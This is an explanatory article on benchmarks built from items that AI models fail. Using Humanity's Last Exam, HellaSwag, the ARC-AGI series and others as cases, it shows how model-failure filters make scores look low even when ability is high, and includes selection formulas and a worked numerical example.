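# Benchmarks built from what AI models fail: why a weakness can look persistent while ability improves

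## What is an adversarially constructed benchmark?

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question or task is called an item, and a model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. An adversarially constructed benchmark is one whose makers selected or designed the items because models fail them. Scores on such a benchmark tend to start low, and people often cite them as evidence of what AI cannot do.

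How good that evidence is depends partly on how well the benchmark measures the skill it is meant to test. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish a task, which is a skill such as answering multiple-choice questions about a passage, from a benchmark, which is one attempt to measure that skill with particular texts and a particular metric. There is no general way to prove that the attempt succeeds. The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during a test, which determines what the model sees, remembers and may use. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised one model's score on the same civics questions from 20.8% to 93.9% by changing how the harness picked the answer out of the model's text.

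A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that top models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest level the test seems to allow. If the top models have similar but low scores, the test is stagnant rather than saturated, and it may still separate better models. They compared the best and fifth-best scores on 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation on 29. Their index measures only how close the top scores are to each other, so a few of the 29 may be stagnant instead.

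### One question dropped, one question kept

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), a set of school science questions from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the basic mechanism. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 multiple-choice questions from exams for pupils aged about 8 to 13. These questions were the candidate pool, meaning all the items that a benchmark's builders write or collect before removing any.

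They then ran two simple programs over the pool. One searched a huge collection of web text for a sentence that matched the question together with one of the answer options. The other chose the option whose words tend most strongly to occur near the question's words. These programs were the adversary models, whose failures decide which items stay. They kept a question only if both programs got it wrong, which is an example of a model-failure filter.

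One question in the pool was about which property of air a barometer measures. The search program found sentences stating that barometers measure air pressure, and the association program found "barometer" and "pressure" together unusually often. The question was removed because both programs answered correctly, though one correct answer would have been enough. Another question was about which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking. The answer is luster, but both programs got it wrong, so the question was kept. The web text had no sentence resembling that fact, and "mineral" occurs unusually often near wrong options such as "hardness".

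The filter kept 2,590 questions, a yield (the share of the candidate pool that survives) of 33%. The search program scored 1% on the test portion of the surviving questions, and only because the rules gave partial credit for ties. It scored 74% on the dropped questions. Weighting the two scores by size gives about 50% for the test portion of the whole pool, so the 1% comes from the selection rather than a general inability of the program.

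The questions the filter kept were also hard for systems other than the two programs. Six other systems, several of them neural networks, scored between 24% and 27% on those questions, about the same as guessing, while most of them scored 50% to 61% on the questions the filter dropped. But Clark and colleagues point out that nearly all of these systems began with a similar text search, so they probably shared some of the two programs' failures.

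How low scores start on a filtered test depends on how strict the filter is. Huang and colleagues built a test of everyday knowledge about Taiwan by running seven adversary models on 2,665 candidate questions and keeping each question that at least one model got wrong. This lenient rule kept 1,696 questions (64%) and lowered the seven models' average score only from 73% to 58%. Within about six weeks, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored above the builders' target range, and the best had reached 91.6%.

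### Four ways of building in difficulty

The most direct way is to drop the items that models solve. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of expert-level questions, a question went on to human reviewers only after leading models had failed it. If the filter keeps only items that every adversary fails, the adversaries necessarily start with a score close to zero, however well they do on the rest of the pool.

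Builders can also ask people to write items until a model fails. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the writer learns at once whether the adversary model answered correctly and has an incentive to find questions that it misses. ANLI, a language-inference test, was built this way. This method has no ready-made candidate pool, and the nearest equivalent is the full record of attempts, including those the model got right. Without that record, a reader cannot tell how many attempts the writers needed per item.

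Other benchmarks are designed around models' known weaknesses, without requiring that a model fail each item before it is included. ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on coloured grids, is mostly of this kind. Its makers removed tasks that program search had solved in 2020 and designed new ones to challenge reasoning models, but they did not filter individual questions by whether language models failed them. A low first score on such a test is therefore an observed result that the selection rule did not guarantee, although the designers' knowledge of where models are weak still influences what they write. Bowman and Dahl think expert-written sets of this sort are useful for diagnosing particular failures but poor as broad measures of a skill, because they lean towards phenomena that researchers already study.

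Finally, researchers can select a "hard" subset of an existing test. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge comes close to this, since its questions came from existing exams and Clark and colleagues published the 5,197 questions they filtered out as an "Easy Set". The arithmetic is the same as for any other filter, but readers can compare the low score on the subset with the score on the full test, as in the calculation above.

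### SWAG and HellaSwag

Researchers began building benchmarks adversarially out of frustration with ordinary tests. By early 2018, AI systems were matching people on popular reading-comprehension benchmarks while still failing on simple variations. Researchers had also found that crowdworkers leave stylistic patterns in the wrong answers they write, so a model can pick the right option without understanding much. Filtering against models seemed to solve both problems.

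Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, tried it on a large scale. Each of their 113,000 questions gives the start of a scene and four possible continuations. In one, a woman sits down at a piano, and the right continuation has her setting her fingers on the keys. Most of the right endings came from real video captions. For the wrong ones a language model generated 1,023 candidates per question, and an automatic procedure chose among them:

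- It trained a group of simple classifiers on 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones.
- On the other 20% it replaced wrong endings that the classifiers spotted easily with wrong endings that they took for real.
- It split the questions afresh and repeated this until the classifiers' accuracy had fallen from about 60% to little better than guessing.

The filter replaced answer options but kept the questions. Human checkers then removed generated endings that were gibberish or too plausible. Five people voting together scored 88% on a sample of the finished test, and the best model scored 59%.

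The gap lasted two months, until Google researchers introduced the language model BERT in October 2018. Their paper, *BERT* (2018), reported 86.3% on SWAG, slightly above the 85% scored by a single human expert.

A follow-up paper, *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), investigated how BERT had done it. BERT still scored 74.8% when it was trained on the endings alone, with the start of each scene hidden. When the words of each ending were scrambled as well, it scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored with the text intact. BERT had mostly learned to recognise the style of the rather weak language model that wrote the wrong endings, a style that the simple classifiers in the filter had been unable to detect.

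They then ran the procedure again with stronger models. OpenAI's first GPT model wrote the wrong endings, the large version of BERT served as the adversary, and they added longer passages from the how-to site WikiHow to the video captions. On the resulting test, HellaSwag, people scored 95.6% and BERT 47.3%. Extrapolating from the trend in existing models, the team estimated that reaching human-level performance would take more than 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics card, unless algorithms or hardware improved. They did improve, and less than four years later OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag and 96.3% on the hard set of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge.

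I would be wrong to read the 95.3% as proof of common sense, however.

In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) deleted the question text from HellaSwag or replaced it with filler Latin, and about 68% of the tested models' predictions stayed the same. A language model they used to annotate the questions marked 85% as having plainly implausible wrong endings. Endings that BERT could not tell from real ones in 2019 are now easy to rule out, so a test that once made models look weak may today make them look better than they are.

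The pattern persists with stronger adversaries. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a legal question bank that was filtered until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, shown the answer options but not the question, chose correctly 20% of the time. Under the same condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, got 52% of the same items right.

### Four claims that a low score is used to support

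People draw at least four conclusions from a low score on a test of this kind:

- Models fail these items.
- Models fail often at this kind of task.
- The failure lasts on a frozen test, a benchmark whose items stay the same so that researchers can compare later models with earlier ones.
- The failure returns on each successor test, a new benchmark that builders make against newer models after an older one has been solved.

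The easiest claim to establish is that models fail the items. A strict filter keeps only items that the adversary models fail, and other models can simply be tested. However, some apparent failures are errors in the answer key, where the official answer is wrong or is not the only defensible one.

A low score on items chosen largely because models got them wrong doesn't show that models often fail at that kind of task. The builders of *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, favoured items that at least two of five models had got wrong. They took 95% of the candidates that four or five models had got wrong, and 9% of those that none had. On the selected grammar items, some models did little better than chance. On 541 items that the builders had checked but not selected, the same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The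 unselected items are probably easier than the full pool, since so many hard ones had gone into the benchmark, so scores on the full pool would fall somewhere in between, but still far above chance.

You can't tell from a benchmark's release-day scores whether a failure will last. BERT's 47.3% on HellaSwag was a correct measurement, but the forecast HellaSwag's makers based on it was far off.

Zellers and colleagues argued that a task counts as solved only when this cycle of rebuilding becomes impossible, and that once models had beaten HellaSwag, someone should make another test in the same format and see where they fail. SWAG partly supports their argument, because BERT's near-human score on it rested largely on style, which the rebuilt test exposed. But Bowman and Dahl note that if a model makes any errors, a benchmark could be built entirely from them. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of a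 million candidate items right. It still misses 1,000, which is enough for a respectable benchmark on which it scores zero. A model that misses one candidate in three can also start at zero on a benchmark built this way, so the two models can be distinguished only by the share of candidates each gets wrong.

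## How were Humanity's Last Exam, the ARC-AGI tests and similar benchmarks selected?

To infer from a low score what share of the candidates a model gets wrong, a reader needs to know what was in the candidate pool, which adversary models the builders used and how many of those models had to fail. Humanity's Last Exam has a strict filter, and its makers published fairly good records of it. ARC-AGI-2 and its successor, ARC-AGI-3, filter in the opposite direction, accepting a task only if people can solve it.

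### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built Humanity's Last Exam after models had scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They wanted questions at the edge of expert knowledge that had one short answer a program could check. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question got in could also become a co-author of the paper.

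The rules for Humanity's Last Exam excluded open-ended questions and anything a quick web search would answer, but allowed very narrow topics, including trivia and local customs. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on the adversary models. They tested text questions on six: GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. They tested questions with a picture (about 14% of the final set) on only four, because o1-mini and o1-preview could not read images. GPT-4o also graded the answers.

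About three quarters of the final questions are exact-match, meaning that the model has to produce the answer itself, such as a number or a name. Every adversary had to get these wrong. The rest are multiple-choice with at least five options, and for these, according to the paper's appendix, one adversary could be right, in case it guessed. If six models guess independently among five options, the chance that all six are wrong is only 26%, so without this allowance the filter would have thrown out about three in four of the questions on which the models were purely guessing. The chance that at most one is right is 66%.

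The multiple-choice rule, as worded in the paper's main text, instead required the models to do worse on average than random guessing. This version can give a different result from the appendix's. If one of six models answers a five-option question correctly, the average is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing, so the question passes under both versions. If one of four models answers a five-option picture question correctly, the average is 25%, so the question passes under the appendix's version but fails under the main text's.

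The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions stumped the models and went on to human reviewers. That is about 19% of attempts, but some questions were probably attempted more than once. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for instance by changing the number of options, and presumably many then tried again. So there were probably fewer than 70,000 distinct questions, and a larger share of them eventually stumped the models. The procedure therefore lies somewhere between dropping the questions that models solve and having people write until a model fails.

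Reviewers with a graduate degree in the field then gave each question one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor refine it. In a second round, the organisers and reviewers approved the best of these questions for the final set. This left 2,500 public questions, about 19% of the 13,000, and a private set that the organisers held back to check whether models had become tuned to the public one. Reviewers did not have to solve the questions, or to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes, so errors in the answer key could go unnoticed.

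After release, the organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but incorrectly without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. This check worked partly as another filter for questions that models fail. Leading models scored about the same before and after the removal.

Humanity's Last Exam describes the models' low scores as "partially by design" because of how the questions were selected. The models used to select them still scored above zero on the finished test: GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The paper attributes this to randomness, because a model that fails a question once may get it right on the next try. The makers chose to leave such questions in, and they warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

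xAI's Grok 2 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which the paper does not list among the models used to filter questions, scored 3.0% and 6.6%, in the same range as the listed models. So questions that the filtering models got wrong were usually too hard for other models of the time as well, and the low scores were not due only to the choice of filtering models.

"Humanity's Last Exam" presents models' low scores as evidence of a significant gap between models and human experts. The selection process can't establish the size of that gap, because it didn't measure how experts would score on questions they hadn't written. A specialist in one field would presumably fail most of the questions in the others. The benchmark's makers also didn't expect the low scores to last, and thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

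### ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require no language or factual knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the series and allows two attempts per test grid.

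*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the first ARC-AGI test. In a 2020 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%. Most of the successful programs used brute-force search, trying large numbers of possible rules until one reproduced the examples. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the test might reward computing power rather than efficient reasoning.

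For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) removed from the evaluation sets every task that any team had solved in the 2020 contest. This is a strict model-failure filter, because a single success by any entry was enough to remove a task. But the entries were search programs from 2020, and the filter applied only to old tasks. The winning program from that contest, Icecuber, scores 17% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The filter may explain some of that drop, though the new tasks are also larger and more complex.

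For the new tasks, the designers studied where reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) go wrong. They found that these models had trouble treating a shape as a symbol whose meaning the puzzle defines, applying several interacting rules at once, and changing how they apply a rule according to context. In one task, the solver has to isolate shapes and stack them at the side of the grid, and a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline determines which side. Chollet and colleagues say that current systems might manage the stacking but struggle to use the cue to choose the side.

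Staff and partners deliberately wrote more tasks than they needed, added unused ones from earlier versions, and tried them out on members of the public. The selection then went as follows:

1. A task stayed in only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. About two thirds of the tasks had just one test grid.
2. The makers divided the tasks among three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them.
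3. They looked for pairs of tasks that a single program could probably solve, and removed the overlap.
4. Two independent testers completed every task in the evaluation sets, and a reviewer other than the author checked additional tasks.

None of these steps involves a language model, and neither the paper nor the launch post describes an item-by-item filter against one. The launch post shows three example tasks that no leading reasoning system had solved, but it doesn't make this a condition for the other tasks. The benchmark's web page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, mentions "existing AI testing" alongside human testing as part of the calibration (making the three sets equally difficult), so model results may have influenced which set a task went into. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2*, a summary by an outside research organisation, also lists the removal of searchable tasks, the new tasks aimed at known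 weaknesses and the human testing, but no filter against language models.

An estimate ARC Prize made at launch is some further evidence that the selection did not force the low scores. Based on tasks carried over from the first version, it estimated that OpenAI's o3 might reach 15% to 20% if given thousands of dollars of computing per task. Such a score would hardly have been possible if the makers had used o3 at that setting to filter out tasks it could solve, as Humanity's Last Exam did with o1.

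ARC Prize reported scores from 0% to 4% at launch. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise, because a system can solve a few tasks by chance or with a trick that happens to fit. On a set of 120 tasks, 5% is six tasks. All seven systems in their May 2025 table scored 3% or less. The table is good evidence that these systems failed, but it can't show which was better.

### What "humans solve 100%" means

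ARC Prize contrasts these low scores with a human score of 100%. The two-person rule guarantees that figure because it excludes any task that fewer than two people solved. In the same way, a strict model-failure filter guarantees that the models used for filtering score near zero.

Individual people score much lower. The launch post gives an average of 60% for the human panel. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted across all candidate tasks, including many later dropped. For the finished benchmark, the figure is 66% of attempted test grids, or 75% when results are aggregated by task. These figures have different bases, and all of them exclude tasks that a participant looked at for five seconds or less. Still, a fair human comparison for a single model's score is probably between 60% and 75%.

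The requirement for human success was also stricter for some tasks than for others, because the number of people who attempted each task ranged from two to ten. Both people had to succeed if only two tried a task, but two successes were still enough if ten tried it.

ARC-AGI-2's requirement that two people independently reach the official answer makes a low model score more informative, because it rules out tasks that nobody can solve and makes errors in the tasks less likely. Humanity's Last Exam has no such requirement. But ARC-AGI-2's requirement also widens the gap between people and models. The designers aimed the new tasks at known weaknesses of models and then discarded those that people found too hard, so the gap is likely to be larger than it would be on a random sample of grid puzzles.

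### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation replaced the static puzzles with small turn-based games, which it calls environments. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The automatic adversary in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a player that acts at random. The makers let it run for a million steps and required that it finish no level beyond the introductory one. They also mapped the states reachable from the start of a level and estimated how often random play would win. Their limit was one win in 10,000 tries, with some tolerance for introductory levels. For example, random play wins the first level of one game once in 355 tries. This filter removes games that a player could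 win by luck. It doesn't select games that language models fail, because a model that understood a game would pass its levels easily.

AI results did influence the design, but more loosely. In July and August 2025 the foundation released three games early, kept three more hidden for scoring, and ran a competition, partly so that early AI tests could check its design choices. The winner used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58%. The top two entries both explored as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a win. ARC-AGI-3's designers, like ARC-AGI-2's, therefore knew a good deal about what current systems could do but did not require a language model to fail each item.

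Ten members of the public tried each environment for the first time, and at least two of them had to finish every level. If fewer did, the environment went back to its developer, who could watch recordings to see where people got stuck. The foundation tested 414 candidate environments with 486 people and released 135 of them, about a third. The human test may not explain all the exclusions, since the makers also screened for bugs and for games that resembled each other.

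Two out of ten is a fairly low bar. If only one person in five can finish a given environment, there is still a 62% chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it. Many environments were finished by six or more people, but we can't infer how many an ordinary person would finish from the headline that humans can solve 100% of them. The makers also excluded sessions in which participants clicked through games with little effort, which seems reasonable but probably makes people look somewhat better.

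The human 100% and the model scores are also not on the same scale. A model's score for a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a human baseline, which is roughly the median for people who completed the level. The ratio of the baseline to the model's number of actions is squared, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. In the human 100% figure, people get full credit for finishing, however many actions they take. Many of them would score well below 100% under the models' rule.

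This does not fully explain the launch results, in which the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any level it completes earns at least about 4% of that level's credit. With such low totals, the models can't have completed many levels beyond the opening ones.

The makers are open about the low starting scores being deliberate. They say the series aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which they call "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions as models improve. In the launch post for ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize had already written that AI will have reached general human ability when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Bowman and Dahl's point about benchmarks built from a model's remaining errors also applies here,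 because a low starting score shows that some such tasks remain but not whether they are becoming rarer.

### Recent tests that filter against models

OpenAI's FrontierScience contains questions in the style of science olympiads and longer problems modelled on real research. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierScience*, report using OpenAI's internal models to filter both kinds. Writers had to change any olympiad question that a model answered correctly, and they discarded or substantially reworked any research problem on which a model scored highly. The team expects the test "to be biased against these models relative to others", but it doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't estimate how large the bias is.

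Some models scored well above zero despite the filter. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research problems, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the former. One possible reason is that GPT-5.2 was stronger than the models used in the filter. Another is that writers could rework a question rather than drop it, and Wang and colleagues describe only "some selection" against the models. Experts chose 160 of the more than 700 questions for the public set and kept the rest private, so we can't infer from that reduction how many questions the models eliminated.

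*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark of unsettled biomedical research questions, has a much fuller record of how its questions were selected. Jeong used three adversary models whose weights anyone can download: GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4. Because the questions have no official answers, a grading model scores each response against a fixed checklist for that question, with criteria such as mentioning a key mechanism or acknowledging that no trial has taken place. A model solves a question if it earns at least half of the points. The hardest part of the benchmark, called the core, consists of questions that all three adversaries failed. In one group of 525 questions, all three failed 49%, and only 6% were easy.

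Jeong ran the adversaries again on the 657 questions in the core, this time with less randomness in their answers. GLM-5.1 solved 27% of the questions that it had supposedly failed, Qwen3.6 solved 12% and DeepSeek-V4 6%. So Jeong kept only the 423 questions that all three failed again. The adversaries score 0% on these by construction, as Jeong notes. Three models from other developers had no part in the selection. Gemini 3 Pro solved 29% of the same questions, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 38% and GPT-5.5 60%.

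Even the smaller set was unstable. In another run at the same setting, 46.5% of the questions near the pass mark switched between failed and solved, and Jeong withdrew an earlier estimate that about 86% of the selection would stay the same. Because a new run would pick a substantially different set, Jeong published the fixed list of 423 questions. On the 346 questions that stayed stable, the three outside models scored four to five points lower but kept their order. The comparison between them therefore seems fairly robust, but whether a question was labelled "hard" depended partly on how three particular models did in one selection run.

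*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests AI agents on professional computer work, such as preparing a machine tool to cut a part or extracting figures from company filings. Specialists contribute projects they have already completed, and the makers describe no rule that a model must fail a task before it is included. They do describe the hardest tier, 38 tasks, as the workflows on which most agents achieve a 0% pass rate. The best agents fully completed one of these tasks. The description doesn't make clear whether the makers chose the tier's tasks by agents' results or by their own judgement. The zeros are a finding only if the makers used their own judgement; otherwise they follow from the tier's definition. The tier's scores are therefore weak evidence about professional work in general.

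The tier also lowers the overall public score. All 38 of its tasks are in the public set of about 150, so they make up a quarter of that set but only about 3% of the full collection of 1,490. When the makers ran one agent on the full collection, it passed a larger share of tasks than on the public set. They still call the public set representative because the agent's pass rates by field correlate strongly between the two (0.89). This correlation shows that the same fields are difficult in both sets, but the public set can still be harder overall.

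When every agent fails a task, the task itself may be at fault. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for command-line work, lists possible causes: a lack of the skill being tested, missing information, the computing environment, the harness, or the program that checks the result. Its main lesson is that such a failure is informative only once someone has found the cause. The evidence is often thin. Of the 78 tasks the study certified as candidates for being truly unsolved, 53 relied on a single recorded run of a reference solution.

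Agents' Last Exam used language models to sort one agent's failures by cause. It attributed 47% to a wrong strategy or to giving up early, 31% to missing knowledge or invented data, and 22% to poor execution. But the scheme had no category for a faulty task or a faulty scoring program, so it could not have detected either.

The table compares the six selection procedures. Where the makers did not publish a clean yield, it gives the nearest figures they did publish.

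| Benchmark | Adversary | Strictness of the filter | Human condition | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Six language models for text questions, four for questions with images | All must fail an exact-match question; one may be right on a multiple-choice question | Experts review each question but need not solve it | About 13,000 questions from over 70,000 attempts; 2,500 public after review |
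| ARC-AGI-2, from Chollet and colleagues | Entries to the 2020 contest, for old tasks only; no language model | One success by any team removes a task | At least two people solve each task; individual success is about 60% to 75% | 51% of the old private set unsolved in 2020 |
| *ARC-AGI-3* | Random play; no language model | At most one win in 10,000 tries, with some tolerance for opening levels | At least two of ten people finish every level | 135 of 414 candidates, after all checks |
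| FrontierScience, from Wang and colleagues | Unnamed internal OpenAI models | Writers change or drop questions that a model answers well | Experts review each question | 160 of over 700 in the public set, by expert choice |
| OpenBioRQ core, from Jeong | GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 | All three must fail, in two separate runs | None, since the questions are unsettled | 49% in one group after the first run; 423 of 657 in the core after the second |
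| *Agents' Last Exam*, hardest tier | Possibly the tested agents themselves | Most agents score 0% | A specialist has already completed the project | 38 of 1,490 tasks |

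## Why does a filtered test show a low score when ability is high?

A model fails a question either because the question is hard for it or because it made a chance error on that attempt. A model-failure filter keeps both kinds and drops almost all the questions the model reliably gets right. The model's score on the remaining questions is therefore a poor guide to its score on the whole candidate pool, and a short formula gives the difference between the two.

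### The selection formula

Let p be the chance that a model solves a particular question on one try. Suppose builders give the model every question in the pool once and keep the ones it fails. A question then survives with chance 1 − p. If the model takes the finished test afresh, its expected score is the average of p over the surviving questions. For a large pool, this is very nearly

expected score on a rerun = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

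where E[...] means the average over all questions in the pool.

If a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 500 questions and a 10% chance of solving each of another 500, its average score is 50%. It fails about 50 questions from the first group and 450 from the second, so the filtered test keeps about 500. On a rerun, the model solves about 45 of the 50 and 45 of the 450, which is 90 out of 500, or 18%.

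The formula can also be written with the pool average, m, and the variance of p, v, which measures how much p differs between questions. Since E[p²] = m² + v, the numerator is m − m² − v, and dividing by 1 − m gives

expected score on a rerun = m − v / (1 − m)

In the example, m is 0.5 and v is 0.16, so the result is 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18, as before. The rerun score is lower than the pool average whenever p varies between questions. If p is the same for every question, the model's failures were due only to chance, and its rerun score equals the pool average. If p is always 0 or 1, the rerun score is zero.

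Real questions seem to be closer to the second case. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) tested three models ten times on each of 30 questions from each of several benchmarks. On widely used tests such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, only 7% to 27% of the questions got both right and wrong answers from the same model. On the rest, each model was either right every time or wrong every time. The samples are small (7% of 30 is two questions), and ten tries can't distinguish a 3% chance of a right answer from no chance. Still, if most questions are like this, a filter that keeps questions after a single failure removes most of the questions a model can answer.

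### Regression to the mean

If people select things by a noisy measurement and then measure them again, the second reading tends to be closer to the average of the original group, an effect called regression to the mean. This is why an adversary model usually scores above zero on the finished test, even though it failed every question during filtering.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains the effect with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, so no analysis of the first ten flips can tell them apart, but ten more flips would.

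Engstrom and colleagues found the same thing in ImageNet-v2, a replica of a well-known image-recognition test. Its builders had asked about ten people whether each photograph fit its label, then matched new photographs to the originals by the share who agreed. The new candidates were probably less clear on the whole, so a high reading for a new photograph was often due to chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 people about each photograph, average agreement was 85.2% for the original test and 80.7% for the replica, although the replica had been slightly ahead in the earlier readings. Image models had scored 11.7 points lower on the replica, but correcting for the selection left only an estimated 3.6 points of that drop unexplained. A model-failure filter selects for low readings instead of high ones, so the second readings come out higher.

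So nobody should score a model on the same run that selected the questions. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, show how misleading this can be. They studied a benchmark that runs coding agents with and without packages of written instructions. One rule decided whether to load the instructions based on the agent's score without them. In the logs, this rule appeared to gain 2 to 3 points. But when they shuffled the labels, so that the instructions could not have had any effect, the rule still appeared to gain 4 to 7 points. On runs they had kept separate, it brought no statistically significant gain.

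Even a long series of failures doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, ran the language model Qwen3-8B 128 times on each of 60 competition mathematics problems, and it never solved 25 of them. When they ran the same model, unchanged, another 128 times, it solved seven of the 25. It solved each of the seven only once, so it was right on only 0.2% of its second set of tries at the 25 problems. A test limited to problems that a model has failed this many times therefore gives that model a score very close to zero, even though it may be able to solve some of them.

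Turning off the deliberate randomness in a model's answers doesn't fully solve this either. Xu and colleagues turned it off and ran the model twice on 200 easier problems, and 15 results still changed between right and wrong. Most such changes arose because servers process many requests together. In a separate comparison, sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

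These findings help to explain why the adversaries scored above zero on Humanity's Last Exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports setting randomness to zero wherever possible. This wasn't possible for OpenAI's o1, which had the highest score of the four adversaries reported. But o1 was probably also the strongest of the four, so randomness may not be the reason for its higher score. Contributors could also revise their questions during review, after the filter, and a different model graded the answers in the final evaluation. Some of the points above zero may come from these changes rather than from luck.

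### A worked example

Benchmark builders often keep a question only if the model fails it more than once. If the model must fail k independent tries, a question it answers correctly with probability p is kept with probability (1 − p)^k, and the expected score on a rerun is E[p(1 − p)^k] / E[(1 − p)^k].

In an invented example, a benchmark's builders start with a pool of 1,000 questions, of which 800 are easy, 150 medium and 50 hard. They filter it with model A, keeping only the questions that A fails five times out of five. When a better model, B, comes out, they test it on the questions they kept, then filter the original pool again using B. The table gives expected numbers, which may not be whole, and the totals come from unrounded figures.

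| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the pool | 800 | 150 | 50 | 1,000 |
| A's chance on one try | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.01 | |
| A's right answers on the pool | 760 | 15 | 0.5 | 775.5 |
| Chance that A fails five times | 0.0000003 | 0.590 | 0.951 | |
| Questions in the first test | 0.0 | 88.6 | 47.5 | 136.1 |
| A's right answers on the first test | 0.0 | 8.9 | 0.5 | 9.3 |
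| B's chance on one try | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.05 | |
| B's right answers on the pool | 784 | 120 | 2.5 | 906.5 |
| B's right answers on the first test | 0.0 | 70.9 | 2.4 | 73.2 |
| Chance that B fails five times | 0.000000003 | 0.0003 | 0.774 | |
| Questions in the second test | 0.0 | 0.05 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| B's right answers on the second test | 0.0 | 0.04 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

A solves about 78% of the pool but only 9.3 of the 136 questions left after filtering, or 7%. B solves 91% of the pool and 54% of the first test, but 5% of the second test, which has only 39 questions.

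The score depends a lot on how strict the filter is. If the builders had required only one failure, about 225 questions would have remained and A would have scored 23% on them. Most of its right answers would have been on 40 easy questions that it had at first failed by bad luck. Requiring five failures removes almost all of these questions.

### Two distortions

Someone who sees only A's launch score of 7% might conclude that A can hardly do this kind of task, although it solves 78% of the pool. Comparing launch scores would also hide the progress from A to B. Launch scores fell from 7% for A to 5% for B, while accuracy on the pool rose from 78% to 91%, which means B makes fewer than half as many errors as A.

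The yield did fall, from 13.6% of the pool to 3.9%, because the builders had to discard far more questions to find ones that B couldn't answer. But a published test usually contains only the questions the builders kept, so readers can't see the drop unless the builders report the yield.

The other distortion appears when researchers freeze the first test and run newer models on it. From A to B, accuracy rose by 13 points on the pool and by 47 points on the frozen test, so progress on the test looks about three and a half times as fast. This is because B improved most on the medium questions, which make up 15% of the pool and 65% of the test.

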